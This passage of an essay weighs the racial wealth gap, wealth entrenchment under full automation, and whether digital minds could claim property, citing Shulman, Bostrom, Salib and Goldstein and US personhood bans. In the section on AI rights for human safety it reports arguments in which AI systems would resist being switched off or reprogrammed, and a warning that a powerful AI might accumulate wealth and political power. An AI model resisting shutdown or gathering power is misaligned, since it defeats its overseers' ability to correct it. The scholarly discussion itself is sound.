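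The simulated wealth gap closes quickly at first. In 1870 white Americans' wealth equalled about 6.6 years of their income, and Black Americans' about one year. Saving 5 per cent of income therefore added 5 per cent to Black wealth but less than 0.8 per cent to white wealth. As Black families accumulate more in the simulation, each year's saving adds proportionately less, and the gap closes more slowly. By 2020 it would still have been 3 to 1, and by 2200, with incomes equal, it would be 1.4 to 1.

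The actual gap of 6 to 1 is twice as large as the simulated one. The economists could reproduce the historical path by assuming that Black Americans had saved 1.3 percentage points less of their income than white Americans and that their assets had gained 0.2 percentage points less a year. People with low incomes have less to spare, and banks, land sellers and employers excluded Black customers and workers for much of the period, so the savings difference does not show that Black Americans were less thrifty.

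There is some direct evidence that a better start would have helped. After emancipation, the Cherokee Nation gave land to Black families, and Miller found in 2020 that the racial wealth gap there later fell relative to the rest of the South. Stephen DeCanio calculated in 1979 that giving Black families everywhere "40 acres and a mule" would have improved their position substantially, but would eventually have raised their wealth per person to at most half that of white people.

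### How much of the gap comes from wrongdoing

The simulated gap of 3 to 1 can't all be attributed to slavery, because it includes some effects of later discrimination. The model takes historical incomes as given, and employers and legislators held down Black workers' incomes by keeping them out of good jobs and schools. When Derenoncourt and colleagues reduced the income gap to its 2020 level from the start, the simulated wealth gap for today fell to 1.8 to 1.

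The part of the gap that the simulation leaves out also has mixed causes. Between 1900 and 1930, when segregation laws were at their harshest, the gap closed by about 0.3 per cent a year, compared with the 1.4 per cent the model predicts. White mobs and officials destroyed or seized Black property in these decades. The economists cite an estimate that Black owners lost farmland worth about $326 billion between 1920 and 2017.

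Since 1980 the stock market has mattered more to the wealth gap between Black and white households. Housing makes up 58 per cent of Black households' assets and 39 per cent of white households'. White households hold about twice as large a share of their assets in stocks as Black households do, and more than twice as large a share in businesses. Share prices have risen five times as much as house prices since 1950, so white households' wealth has grown faster even where Black investors were treated fairly. A family that bought shares in 1985 was lucky in its timing, but it also needed spare money, and past wrongs help explain which families had any.

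The latest figures use medians, which describe the household in the middle. Parker and Williams (2026), in *Black Wealth Fell by a Quarter. The Next Congress Must Respond*, give a Black median of $36,800 for 2025. DeSilver (2026), in a Pew Research Center article on household wealth, gives the same figure, down from $49,100 in 2022, and a white median of $332,100. The ratio of white to Black median wealth was thus about 9 to 1, up from just over 6 to 1 three years earlier. Pew retitled the article *How Household Wealth Varies by Race and Ethnicity in the U.S.* later the same day and removed the analysis pending further review, so the ratio may change. Neither ratio is comparable with the 6 to 1 in the long series, which uses averages and so reflects the holdings of very rich households.

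A fall of a quarter in three years cannot be a direct effect of slavery. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that Black families' median income fell, while the median for all families rose by 7 per cent. A family with little wealth has less to draw on when its income falls, so past disadvantage can make the loss of income more damaging.

None of these studies estimates what share of present wealth is unjust. A gap between groups measures how much worse off one group is, but doesn't show that the other group holds the difference. A white family that arrived from Italy in 1910 may have gained from segregated housing and jobs without owning anything that traces to slavery. American slaveholders lost their property in people in 1865, but the freed people and their children remained poor. The evidence that past wrongs still harm people is therefore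 stronger than the evidence that particular owners hold the proceeds, and the case for rectification has to address both claims.

### Would full automation make present shares permanent?

The racial wealth gap narrowed mainly because Black Americans, who had little wealth, could save from their earnings. If machines did all paid work, nobody could catch up by saving wages.

An essay on the blog No Set Gauge argues that full automation would freeze the distribution of wealth. Scott Alexander restates the argument and replies to it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If AI systems did all labour, including starting companies, nobody could move up by taking a job or founding a business. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and each owner's share of the total would stay about the same.

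Inequality might increase sharply just before full automation, as shares in AI companies rise. Governments might also become less willing to redistribute, because they would no longer need educated and prosperous workers to keep the country strong.

The formula for the inherited share points the same way. If owners of capital receive all income, α is 1 and the term for saving out of wages disappears:

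φ = b / (b + 0) = 1

Once everyone who had saved from wages had died, all wealth would be inherited, however fast the economy grew.

An example shows how much difference wages make. One family holds 1,000 and another holds 100, and both earn 5 per cent a year on their holdings. In the first case each family also saves 20 a year from wages, and in the second neither family has wages.

| Year | Holdings with wages | Ratio | Holdings without wages | Ratio |
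|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 and 100 | 10 | 1,000 and 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,880 and 414 | 4.5 | 1,629 and 163 | 10 |
| 25 | 4,341 and 1,293 | 3.4 | 3,386 and 339 | 10 |
| 50 | 15,654 and 5,334 | 2.9 | 11,467 and 1,147 | 10 |

With wages, a family that starts with W₀ has the following amount after n years:

(W₀ + 400) × 1.05ⁿ − 400

A steady wage works like an extra 400 of capital for each family, because 400 would yield 20 a year at 5 per cent. The ratio therefore approaches 1,400/500, or 2.8, and never reaches 1 unless the families save more as time goes on. Wages do not change the absolute difference between the families, which grows from 900 to about 10,321 with or without them.

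### What happens if the assumptions fail

The ratio stays at 10 only if both families earn the same return, neither spends any capital, nobody taxes them, and neither fortune is divided among heirs. Changing one assumption at a time in the case without wages gives these results:

| Change | Ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The richer family earns 6 per cent | 16 |
| Each family spends 20 a year | The poorer family runs out of money in the sixth year |
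| A tax takes 2 per cent of wealth a year and the families share the revenue equally | 1.8 |
| Four heirs divide the larger fortune and one inherits the smaller | 2.5 per heir |

The assumption of equal returns is the most doubtful on the evidence so far. Derenoncourt and colleagues estimate that white Americans' assets have gained about 0.3 percentage points more a year than Black Americans' since 1980. If wages disappeared and that difference continued, a wealth gap of 6 to 1 would widen to about 7 to 1 in 50 years. Good AI advice might remove the difference in returns, but it would not give small investors access to private companies that accept only large investors.

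The assumption about spending has a more serious problem, which is that families without wages still have to eat. Spending 20 a year uses up a much larger part of a small fortune than of a large one. The poorer family earns only 5 in the first year, so it has to sell capital to cover the other 15. Its share can therefore stay fixed only if somebody else pays its living costs.

Dividing fortunes among heirs narrows the gap between families less than the table suggests. If both families have four children, each heir of the richer family still gets 10 times as much as each heir of the poorer one, and children of the rich often marry each other. Alexander notes that a tycoon's fortune shrinks to a sixteenth after two generations of four children each, but he doubts that this would matter much, because other tycoons would keep their fortunes whole. People who lived indefinitely would have no heirs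 to divide their fortunes among.

Alexander puts more hope in taxes, because voters who now tolerate large fortunes for the sake of economic growth might be less tolerant of rich people who don't work and never die. He thinks it fairly likely that a democratic government would tax wealth until the return on it fell below the economy's growth rate, so that old fortunes became an ever smaller part of the whole. The tax in the table has this effect only because the revenue is split equally between the two families. If the government taxed both at 2 per cent and spent the money on something else, the ratio would stay at 10.

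Alexander also considers people saving part of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 and early investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the payment has $25 million a year later. A person who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion, so the saver would still be 40,000 times poorer than the billionaire. But the saver would be 500 times richer than someone who had just received their first $50,000. Alexander therefore suggests that the more interesting inequality might be between generations, because people alive at the start would be far ahead of those born later. That advantage would be arbitrary, since it would depend entirely on when a person was born.

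Alexander also raises other possibilities that are harder to assess. AI might kill everyone, or goods might become so abundant that only prestige goods are scarce. Well-disposed AI systems might also equalise wealth slowly, letting the rich enjoy their position for a generation or two so that they don't feel robbed. This method resembles Bentham's, but Alexander is not optimistic about it, because companies and governments would have to let AI systems act on their own moral judgement instead of following orders.

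### Sharing income or sharing capital

Whether a government could undo the freeze depends partly on what it gave people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare proposals for supporting everyone once AI can do most work. They arrange them by how much control citizens would have over capital:

- **Philanthropy:** rich owners choose to make transfers to everyone else.
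- **Universal basic income:** the state pays everyone cash.
- **Sovereign wealth fund:** the state owns capital and distributes the dividends.
- **Universal basic capital:** the state gives each citizen assets such as shares, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- **Capital with kill switches:** citizens can also physically shut down some of the machines they own, as workers now withhold their labour in a strike.

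In the example of the two families, a cash payment that both spend in full keeps the poorer family alive but leaves the ratio of their wealth at 10. If each family saves 20 a year from the payment, the ratio falls to 2.9, as it does with wages. A single transfer of 200 from the richer family to the poorer one would immediately reduce the ratio to 800/300, or about 2.7, and it would stay there.

Supporters of shared capital worry that people who live on cash payments would depend on a state that no longer needs them. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little. They also give three possible reasons for the state to hand out shares instead of cash that people could use to buy them: people might save too little, concentrated ownership might give a few owners dangerous political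 power, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

They deliberately leave aside how the state would raise the money, and the entrenchment objection applies to that question. If nearly all income came from capital, the state would have to take most of its revenue from people who already owned capital and expected to keep it. The larger these owners' initial share, the more of the economy their expectations would cover.

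Automation would also weaken Bentham's argument that equal shares would need constant correction. In an economy without wages, where everyone earns the same return, far less would disturb equal shares. Some people would still squander what they received, which is one reason to limit selling, as some versions of universal basic capital do. But a legislator could make one large correction and expect most of it to last.

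## Do digital minds gain a claim when human title is weak?

Much present wealth is arbitrary and some of it is unjust, which weakens the owners' case for keeping it but does not show that digital minds should have it instead. Suppose Martin owns a hydroelectric dam on land that his great-grandfather seized from the Lowe family, and a nearby data centre could use the dam's electricity to run ten thousand digital minds. The seizure weakens Martin's claim to the dam, but it gives the digital minds no claim to the electricity, because nobody took the land from them.

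Leaving aside the cost of a transfer, let w be the weight of Martin's right, d the weight of the digital minds' claim, and h the weight of the best claim that any other human has. The digital minds should get the electricity only if:

d > w and d > h

Evidence of the seizure lowers w and does not change d. It raises h because it also supports the Lowes' claim. If Martin had merely been lucky, for example by honestly buying a valley that turned out to be ideal for a dam, w might still be low, but nobody in particular would have a better title, and the digital minds would still need a reason of their own to claim the property.

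Digital minds might base a claim on how much they would benefit, on work they had done, on a wrong or restriction they had suffered, or on an equal right to natural resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare digital minds with humans in general, not with people who have been robbed, so any ranking of digital minds against robbed people on one of these grounds is an inference from the moral tradition behind that ground.

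### Will there be any claimants?

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible and a 73 per cent chance that they will ever exist. The median estimate for the first existing by 2030 was 20 per cent, rising to 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

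Caviola and Saad then asked the experts to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to imagine the world ten years later. The experts estimated how likely it was that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently make certain claims of their own accord. The median estimate was 88 per cent for claims to have good or bad experiences, 80 per cent for claims to deserve legal protection from harm, and 70 per cent for claims to deserve civil rights such as self-ownership or the vote.

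The sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, and 10,000 is a low threshold if there are billions of digital minds. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some inner experience within a decade. AI systems' reports about their own experiences are also unreliable evidence. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey expected 14 per cent of AI systems built for conversation to claim experiences they do not have, and 11.5 per cent of digital minds to deny experiences they do have.

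A digital mind may not need experience to have a claim. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls, who counted people as full members of society if they had two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. An AI system with both powers would be a person, and its claims would carry weight in their own right. They do not think that current systems have these powers, or that future systems will develop them by accident.

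Some readers will reject Rawls's test, as Lazar briefly did in earlier work, because it allows for a person who feels nothing. Others might add sentience to the test. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that citizens reasonably disagree about the nature of consciousness, so a liberal state should not make membership depend on one side's view. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that human-like rights do require consciousness, and that today's neural networks are unlikely to have it. They also argue that even if a frontier system were conscious, its consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that the way such systems work in swarms makes this problem worse.

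If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, Bentham's case for security would partly apply to a mind that felt nothing. Such a mind could not feel the pain of disappointment, but it could make plans, and on Kelly's reading of Bentham, everyone needs some security in order to plan. Neither work draws this conclusion, and it would not settle how much such a mind should own. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply extending human rights to artificial persons, who would differ from humans in what they need to survive and why they cooperate. Personhood would entitle the minds in the data centre to have their claims considered, but they would still have to explain why they should get Martin's electricity.

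### Greater benefit from resources

Utilitarians think resources should go wherever they do the most good. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds might get more well-being from resources than humans do.

A digital mind needs no food or housing, and the hardware to run it will probably become much cheaper than keeping a human alive. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains a human for one month could sustain a digital mind for 120 months.

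Digital minds could also live faster, because signals travel much more quickly through computer hardware than through nerves. A digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. More speed requires more hardware, but Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains to stay roughly proportional to the cost until speeds approach the technical limits.

They do not discuss an awkward consequence of this. Bentham's case for moving money from rich to poor depends on diminishing marginal utility. If a digital mind's thousandth pound bought as much extra life as its first, the same reasoning could favour giving money to a rich digital mind over a hungry human.

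Engineered minds might also feel stronger pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal improves them by nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that natural selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure. Designers could create minds whose best experiences were as good as the worst pains are bad.

A digital mind might also have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, this mind would do very well with almost no resources. But it would gain nothing from Martin's electricity beyond what it needs to keep running. Preferences that are so easy to satisfy are a better reason to create such minds than to give more resources to existing ones.

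Whether anyone has a reason to create digital minds is a separate dispute. On a strict person-affecting view, morality concerns only how existing people fare, so nobody has a duty to bring happy minds into existence, and any harm to existing humans would be a reason not to. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict view, because it also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. Once digital minds exist, their interests count under this view too, so humans can no longer rely on it as a defence.

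The argument from benefit does not depend on a weak human title. Apart from alarm and disappointment, a utilitarian would have the same reason to give the digital minds the electricity if Martin had built the dam on honestly bought land. His weak title matters more to people who think it wrong to redistribute someone's possessions merely because others would benefit more. Martin cannot rely on that objection if the dam is not rightfully his, but the Lowes can.

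Poor humans would usually gain more than Martin from his wealth, but less than digital minds that live on a fraction of the cost, so this ground favors the digital minds. Bentham's priority for subsistence would protect a starving person against a digital mind that merely wanted a better life, but it would help less if the digital mind was also about to die. Shulman and Bostrom point out that companies might routinely delete older minds to make room for more profitable ones, so a mind capable of living for centuries might last only a short time unless someone paid to keep it running.

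The experts doubted that individual digital minds would soon have enormous capacities for well-being. Caviola and Saad asked them what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from individuals with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero. Some experts saw little commercial reason to build such minds, and others questioned whether one can compare welfare across such different minds.

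This is weaker evidence against Shulman and Bostrom than it may seem, because their definition concerns how efficiently a mind turns resources into well-being. A digital mind with a human's capacity for well-being would qualify if supporting it cost a small enough fraction of what supporting a human costs. The median expert also expected digital minds to collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. If so, the pressure on human wealth would come mainly from the number of digital minds.

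### Payment for work

Workers can claim their pay even if somebody else would put the money to better use. Followers of Locke and socialists such as Thompson went further and based property itself on labour. Two tentative proposals in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) point in the same direction, though the paper does not offer a labour theory of property. The first is that an AI system capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. The second is that AI systems that help bring about very powerful AI, and turn out to share human aims, may deserve compensation for the benefit they bring to others.

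A labour claim covers only what the labour produced. If the ten thousand minds designed a better turbine for Martin's dam, they could ask for part of the extra electricity, but not for what the dam had produced before they existed. The engineers who built the minds and the investors who paid for the hardware would want a share too. Thompson's problem of dividing a harvest between the ploughman and the owner of the plough would be harder here, because the owner of a digital mind would regard it as the plough rather than the ploughman.

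Market wages might leave the digital workers with very little. Shulman and Bostrom expect that people could keep producing digital minds until wages fell to the cost of running one more. Suppose a digital mind costs £100 a year to run and its work first sells for £10,000 a year. Copies would keep entering the market until the price of that work was close to £100. The digital workers would have nothing left to save, and a human doing the same job could not live on the wage.

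If digital minds deserve payment for unpaid work, so did the people whom Parliament forced into apprenticeship after 1833 and the enslaved people before them, and these human claims are older. Some of what they produced may survive in present fortunes, which no digital mind helped to build. Their descendants do have to show that they inherited the claim, which a digital mind asking for its own wages would not have to do.

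A digital mind would have a more direct claim to itself. If an AI system had the moral status of a person and had to serve its owner for life, it would be a slave by Bentham's definition. The owner's right to it would then have no weight on Lovett's scale, although neither Bentham nor Lovett was writing about AI. The same facts would defeat the human title and establish the digital mind's claim. Once freed, the mind would still need hardware and electricity belonging to other people, much as freed people in the American South needed land.

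### Compensation for wrongs and restrictions

In the tradition of corrective justice, to which Nozick's principle of rectification belongs, victims of a wrong can demand compensation whether or not they are efficient at turning money into happiness. Bostrom and Shulman think current methods of training AI would be extremely unethical if used on humans, because they involve manipulation, frequent deletion and replacement, and no informed consent. They think it is not obvious whether present systems have any consciousness, but they expect the moral case for changing these practices to grow stronger as AI systems become more like humans.

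Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that if developers have to confine an AI system with dangerous goals, the system may deserve compensation for what it gave up for public safety. Similarly, a government that quarantines a healthy traveller may owe her something for the weeks she lost, even if it was right to detain her.

Bostrom and Shulman think the case for compensation is strongest when society can pay after the need for intense safety measures has passed. They therefore want developers to store the most advanced systems so that somebody can revive them later, and they suggest that a storage budget of about 0.1 per cent of a system's running costs may be reasonable.

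Storage would also avoid a problem that weakens old human claims, although Bostrom and Shulman do not make this comparison. The Lowes who lost the valley are dead, and their great-grandchildren have to argue about what they would have inherited. A mind revived after a hundred years in storage would itself be the victim, possibly with a complete record of its treatment, so Sher's argument that claims shrink from one generation to the next would not apply.

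If a developer wronged one mind and somebody later revived ten copies of it, the developer should not owe ten times as much. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may hold some rights collectively. Ten copies with a joint claim to £1,000 would then receive £100 each.

The digital minds could bring these claims against the developer, or against the public that benefited from the restriction. They would have no such claim against Martin, however weak his title, unless he had profited from their mistreatment. The Lowes do have a claim against him, and theirs is older. The two groups would compete only if the same debtor owed both, as a government with a limited fund might. That debtor would then have a good reason to pay the humans first, because a stored mind loses little by waiting, while a human claimant may die before being paid.

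### Equal shares of natural resources

Nobody made the river behind Martin's dam. Henry George thought that land belongs equally to everyone, including newborn children who have done no work and suffered no wrong. George did not consider digital minds, but a principle that Shulman and Bostrom discuss would include them. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence.

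A weak human title helps the digital minds more here than on the other grounds. Nobody produced the river, so Martin has no special right to it, and others may have an equal right. This argument covers the value of the site and the water, but not the dam and the turbines, which people built.

Landless humans would have an equal claim, and usually an earlier one, since some have gone without their share of the earth for sixty years before a particular digital mind is created. George's principle therefore gives no reason to favour digital minds over poor people, though it would eventually require human landowners to share with both. If 80 digital minds joined the 20 people on the castaways' island, an equal share would fall from 5 acres to 1.

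Sharing resources with digital minds might be easier beyond the earth. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the vast majority of resources even in the Solar System lie in outer space, where existing property arrangements offer no stable framework. Few people have made plans that depend on owning those resources, so a law giving digital minds a share would disappoint hardly anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the rights of digital beings and property claims beyond the earth among the issues that need new institutions early.

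### How the law keeps AI systems without property

Digital minds would be the extreme case of Persad's newcomers without established expectations. They would begin with no savings, no vote and no family to inherit from, and under current American law they could not own anything they might expect to keep.

Several American states have passed laws to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. In 2022 Idaho declared that AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). A Utah statute defines legal personhood as legal rights and obligations, and forbids any governmental entity to grant it to AI or recognise AI as having it (Utah Legislature 2024). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and every type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy.

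AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts North Dakota as a fourth state with a ban. Liebman explains that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill, so the law defines "person" but does not forbid granting personhood later. He also notes that Idaho and Utah left corporate personhood intact, although corporations are not human either.

These statutes exclude AI systems from ownership by denying them legal personhood. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would explicitly bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including land, intellectual property and financial accounts. Whatever an AI system generated would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. In April 2026 the bill was still in committee in the Ohio House.

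Other states have considered similar measures. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). Delaware, by contrast, is considering a law that would let AI agents manage businesses (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

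Supporters of the bans reasonably worry that companies could blame their software for harm and escape liability. But a legislature can make companies liable without permanently barring AI systems from owning anything. The Regulatory Review found no expiry date or provision for scientific review in any of the laws and bills it examined. It suggests that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

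A time limit would have another advantage, which The Regulatory Review does not mention. Under the Ohio bill, companies would own everything their AI systems produced, and their shareholders would come to rely on the income. The longer this lasted, the more a later law favouring digital minds would disappoint them, and they might demand compensation as slave owners did. Shareholders who knew the rule would lapse after ten years would have less reason to count on it. Mill gave a similar reason for not compensating holders of Tudor monopolies.

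### Property rights for the sake of human safety

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems at least as capable as humans, whether or not they are conscious, the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who injure them. Under present law such a system belongs to its company, which would want to switch it off or reprogram it if their goals differed. The system would have a reason to resist, and humans would have a reason to act before it could. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides would do better at peace, but each has an incentive to disable the other.

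Contracts would give both humans and AI systems something to lose from conflict. People might trade computing power for a cancer cure, which would leave both sides better off. As a simplified example, suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to one side and trade is worth 10 a year. That side gains more from peace if it expects trade to last longer than ten years. AI systems would also need property rights, because a contract is worthless to someone who cannot keep the proceeds.

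Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would work less well, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because one side would gain from it only what the other lost. They also think political rights are probably unnecessary.

The proposal would not transfer existing wealth to AI systems. Martin would keep his dam unless he sold it or the Lowes recovered it. But an AI system that had bought a year's computing power could plan to use it, and Bentham's argument for security would begin to apply to its holdings.

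Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AI systems property rights because the systems may be dangerous to humans. This resembles the argument that Britain paid slave owners because they could obstruct abolition. An argument based on human safety gives much less support to digital minds that could suffer but pose no threat, and those are the minds that most need protection.

The proposal could also backfire. AI Frontiers warns that a powerful AI system might use its rights to accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense. Salib and Goldstein expect the rights to reduce the danger overall. They add that the law could then deter AI systems with fines, which have no effect on a system that owns nothing.

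### Manufactured claimants and expectations

Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. A few irresponsible parents could bankrupt a welfare system, so governments would probably limit how fast people could reproduce. Makers of digital minds could create claimants just as easily.

Suppose a government divides £10 billion a year equally among a million people, who receive £10,000 each. It then admits digital minds on the same terms. If a company can run a digital mind for £100 a year and keep the rest of its payment, it will profit by making more until there are 100 million recipients. Each then receives £100, which is enough to run a digital mind but not to support a human.

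Companies could manufacture votes in the same way, as AI Frontiers points out. They could also avoid liability. According to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split a business among many of them, each with very little money to pay for any harm it caused.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that makers might have to deposit enough money to support the minds they create, or obtain permits from a fixed quota. People who copied themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. One could extend this last rule to natural resources. If one of the 20 people on the island made 80 digital minds, that person and the 80 minds would share that person's 5 acres, and the other 19 people would each keep their 5 acres.

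The rule protects the other islanders, but it leaves the new minds with about a sixteenth of an acre each because of something their maker did. They are as innocent as the settlers' infant children at Waldron's waterhole. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them. Withholding what the copies need to survive would be much harder to defend. Making the maker pay would be better, but a maker who used one of Zucca's nearly empty companies might have no assets to seize.

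Makers could choose how many digital minds exist and what those minds expect. Someone might build a million minds that felt certain of inheriting Kent. They would suffer real disappointment when they did not inherit it, and a rule that protected every expectation would reward their maker for causing it. Brown's test of legitimacy ties an expectation to the public agency responsible for creating it. If his reasoning extends to private makers, the maker should be responsible for the disappointment, and the people of Kent owe the minds nothing on that account.

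A maker who wanted to protect human property would build minds that expected nothing. Bentham's sum would then include no disappointment from them, however little they had. Shulman and Bostrom think it might be permissible to create minds that reliably support human property rights. They concede that people would be uneasy about parents who engineered a child's loyalties before birth, but they see two differences. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to preserve. Programmers might also be able to shape a mind's loyalties without the hidden conflicts that such engineering could cause in a human.

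In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent does not reliably protect digital minds when somebody has engineered it. An unusually compliant mind might also copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass, because employers would want workers like that. The same caution should apply to expectations. A company that designs its workers to want no wages cannot cite their contentment as evidence that it pays them fairly. The work they have done and any mistreatment they have suffered are better evidence of what they deserve, because the company cannot change those facts by changing what the workers expect.

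## How much human wealth could still be protected

Even if the entrenchment objection is largely right and many owners have only a weak claim to what they hold, digital minds would still need their own grounds for claiming it. Humans might also still have a good case for protecting some of their wealth. The strength of that case depends on whether the law protects each person's present holdings, a minimum for every person, or humanity's total wealth.

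### Holdings, minimums and totals

Imagine ten people who own 1,000 units of wealth between them. One has 910 and the other nine have 10 each. A law that protects present holdings leaves these amounts unchanged. A law that guarantees everyone at least 40 takes 270 from the richest person to bring the others up to that level. It protects 400 and leaves 600 open to other claims, perhaps from a family that the richest person's ancestors robbed, or from digital minds. A law that protects the human total keeps all 1,000 in human hands, but it could redistribute the wealth so that everyone has 100.

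Protecting present holdings is open to all four charges against security of expectations. The alternatives escape some of them:

| Charge | Present holdings | A minimum for everyone | The human total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores how holdings arose | Open to it | Escapes | Escapes for wrongs between humans |
| Argues in a circle | Open to it | Escapes if based on need | Open to it if based on expectation |
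| Counts only owners | Open to it | Escapes for humans | Leaves out digital minds |
| Entrenches past wrongs | Open to it | Mostly escapes | Escapes for wrongs between humans |

The argument for a minimum is not circular if it rests on people's need for food and housing, because they would need these under any law. A minimum doesn't correct past wrongs, since the Reeds' grandchildren would get the same amount as everyone else, but it would not prevent them from asking for compensation.

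A court could return the Reeds' stolen farm without changing what humans own in total, because the theft moved it from one human family to another. But if humans had grown rich by making digital minds work without pay, protecting the human total would protect the proceeds of that wrong. It would also be circular to argue that humans should keep everything because they have always expected to, when the law has never let digital minds own anything.

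Protecting humans' total wealth doesn't settle how they should divide it. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude that once AI can do all essential work, only policies aimed at capital, such as universal basic capital or a basic income funded by capital taxes, can substantially reduce inequality.

Their model also shows the limits of sharing among humans. If capital K earns a return r, and foreigners or autonomous AI systems own a fraction ζ of it, a country's own people receive:

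(1 − ζ)rK

If AI systems own 99 per cent of a country's capital, its people can share only the remaining 1 per cent of the income from that capital, however fairly they share it, unless the government taxes the AI systems too. The same would be true if foreigners owned the 99 per cent.

### Shulman and Bostrom's three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries:

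- **Policy A:** humans get everything.
- **Policy B:** super-beneficiaries get everything.
- **Policy C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

They accept that a simple utilitarian would choose policy B, and would let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. But policy C is about 99.99 per cent as good by that standard. They suggest it may also be more than 90 per cent as good as policy A for humans, because digital minds could make the world so much richer.

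Policy C is attractive to both sides before anyone knows who will prevail. Suppose policies A and B are equally likely, and each side counts the other's favourite as worth nothing. The gamble is then worth 50 per cent of the best outcome to each side, while policy C is worth 99.99 per cent to the utilitarian and 90 per cent to the humans. Shulman and Bostrom add that policy C hedges against moral error and reflects people's differing moral views.

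A ten-thousandth would be a disastrous share of today's wealth. Total wealth would have to grow 10,000-fold for that share to equal what humans own now. If it grew a millionfold, the same share would make humans 100 times richer on average. Policy C is therefore a proposal for a much larger economy, and gives no reason to take 99.99 per cent of anyone's property today.

The 90 per cent figure is less secure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach it, and suggests that they may be relying on diminishing marginal utility. Whether that supports the figure depends on how quickly the benefit of additional wealth falls.

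Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Humans who receive a ten-thousandth instead of everything lose four of these increases. For that to be only a tenth of the total benefit, everything would have to be worth 40 increases, or 10⁴⁰ times the wealth at which well-being is zero. But suppose well-being has a ceiling and depends on wealth x as follows:

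well-being = x / (x + k)

Here k is the wealth that brings someone halfway to the ceiling. A person reaches 90 per cent of the ceiling with 9k, so policy C works if equal shares of everything would give each human about 90,000k. That condition is far easier to meet. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is therefore plausible if human well-being levels off, but the commentary notes that Bostrom once suggested that advanced technology might give people new and expensive ways to live better.

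Shulman and Bostrom also think that preserving human property and social privileges could be a "wise practical compromise", even if the best moral theory would not recommend it. They compare humans to minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Most of these examples are better precedents for guaranteeing a minimum than for protecting present holdings. People support the elderly and disabled because of their needs, and would not normally think that a disability entitles a billionaire to keep every share. The royal family is a better precedent for preserving inherited wealth, but a more controversial one.

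The commentary also argues that a government could pay humans more than digital minds because humans cost more to keep alive. An equal basic income might be too small for humans to live on if many digital minds shared it. Disabled people often receive benefits that others do not, and few people call this unfair discrimination. This argument justifies a higher minimum for humans, but it does not settle how many people or digital minds the government can afford to support.

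### Minimum shares

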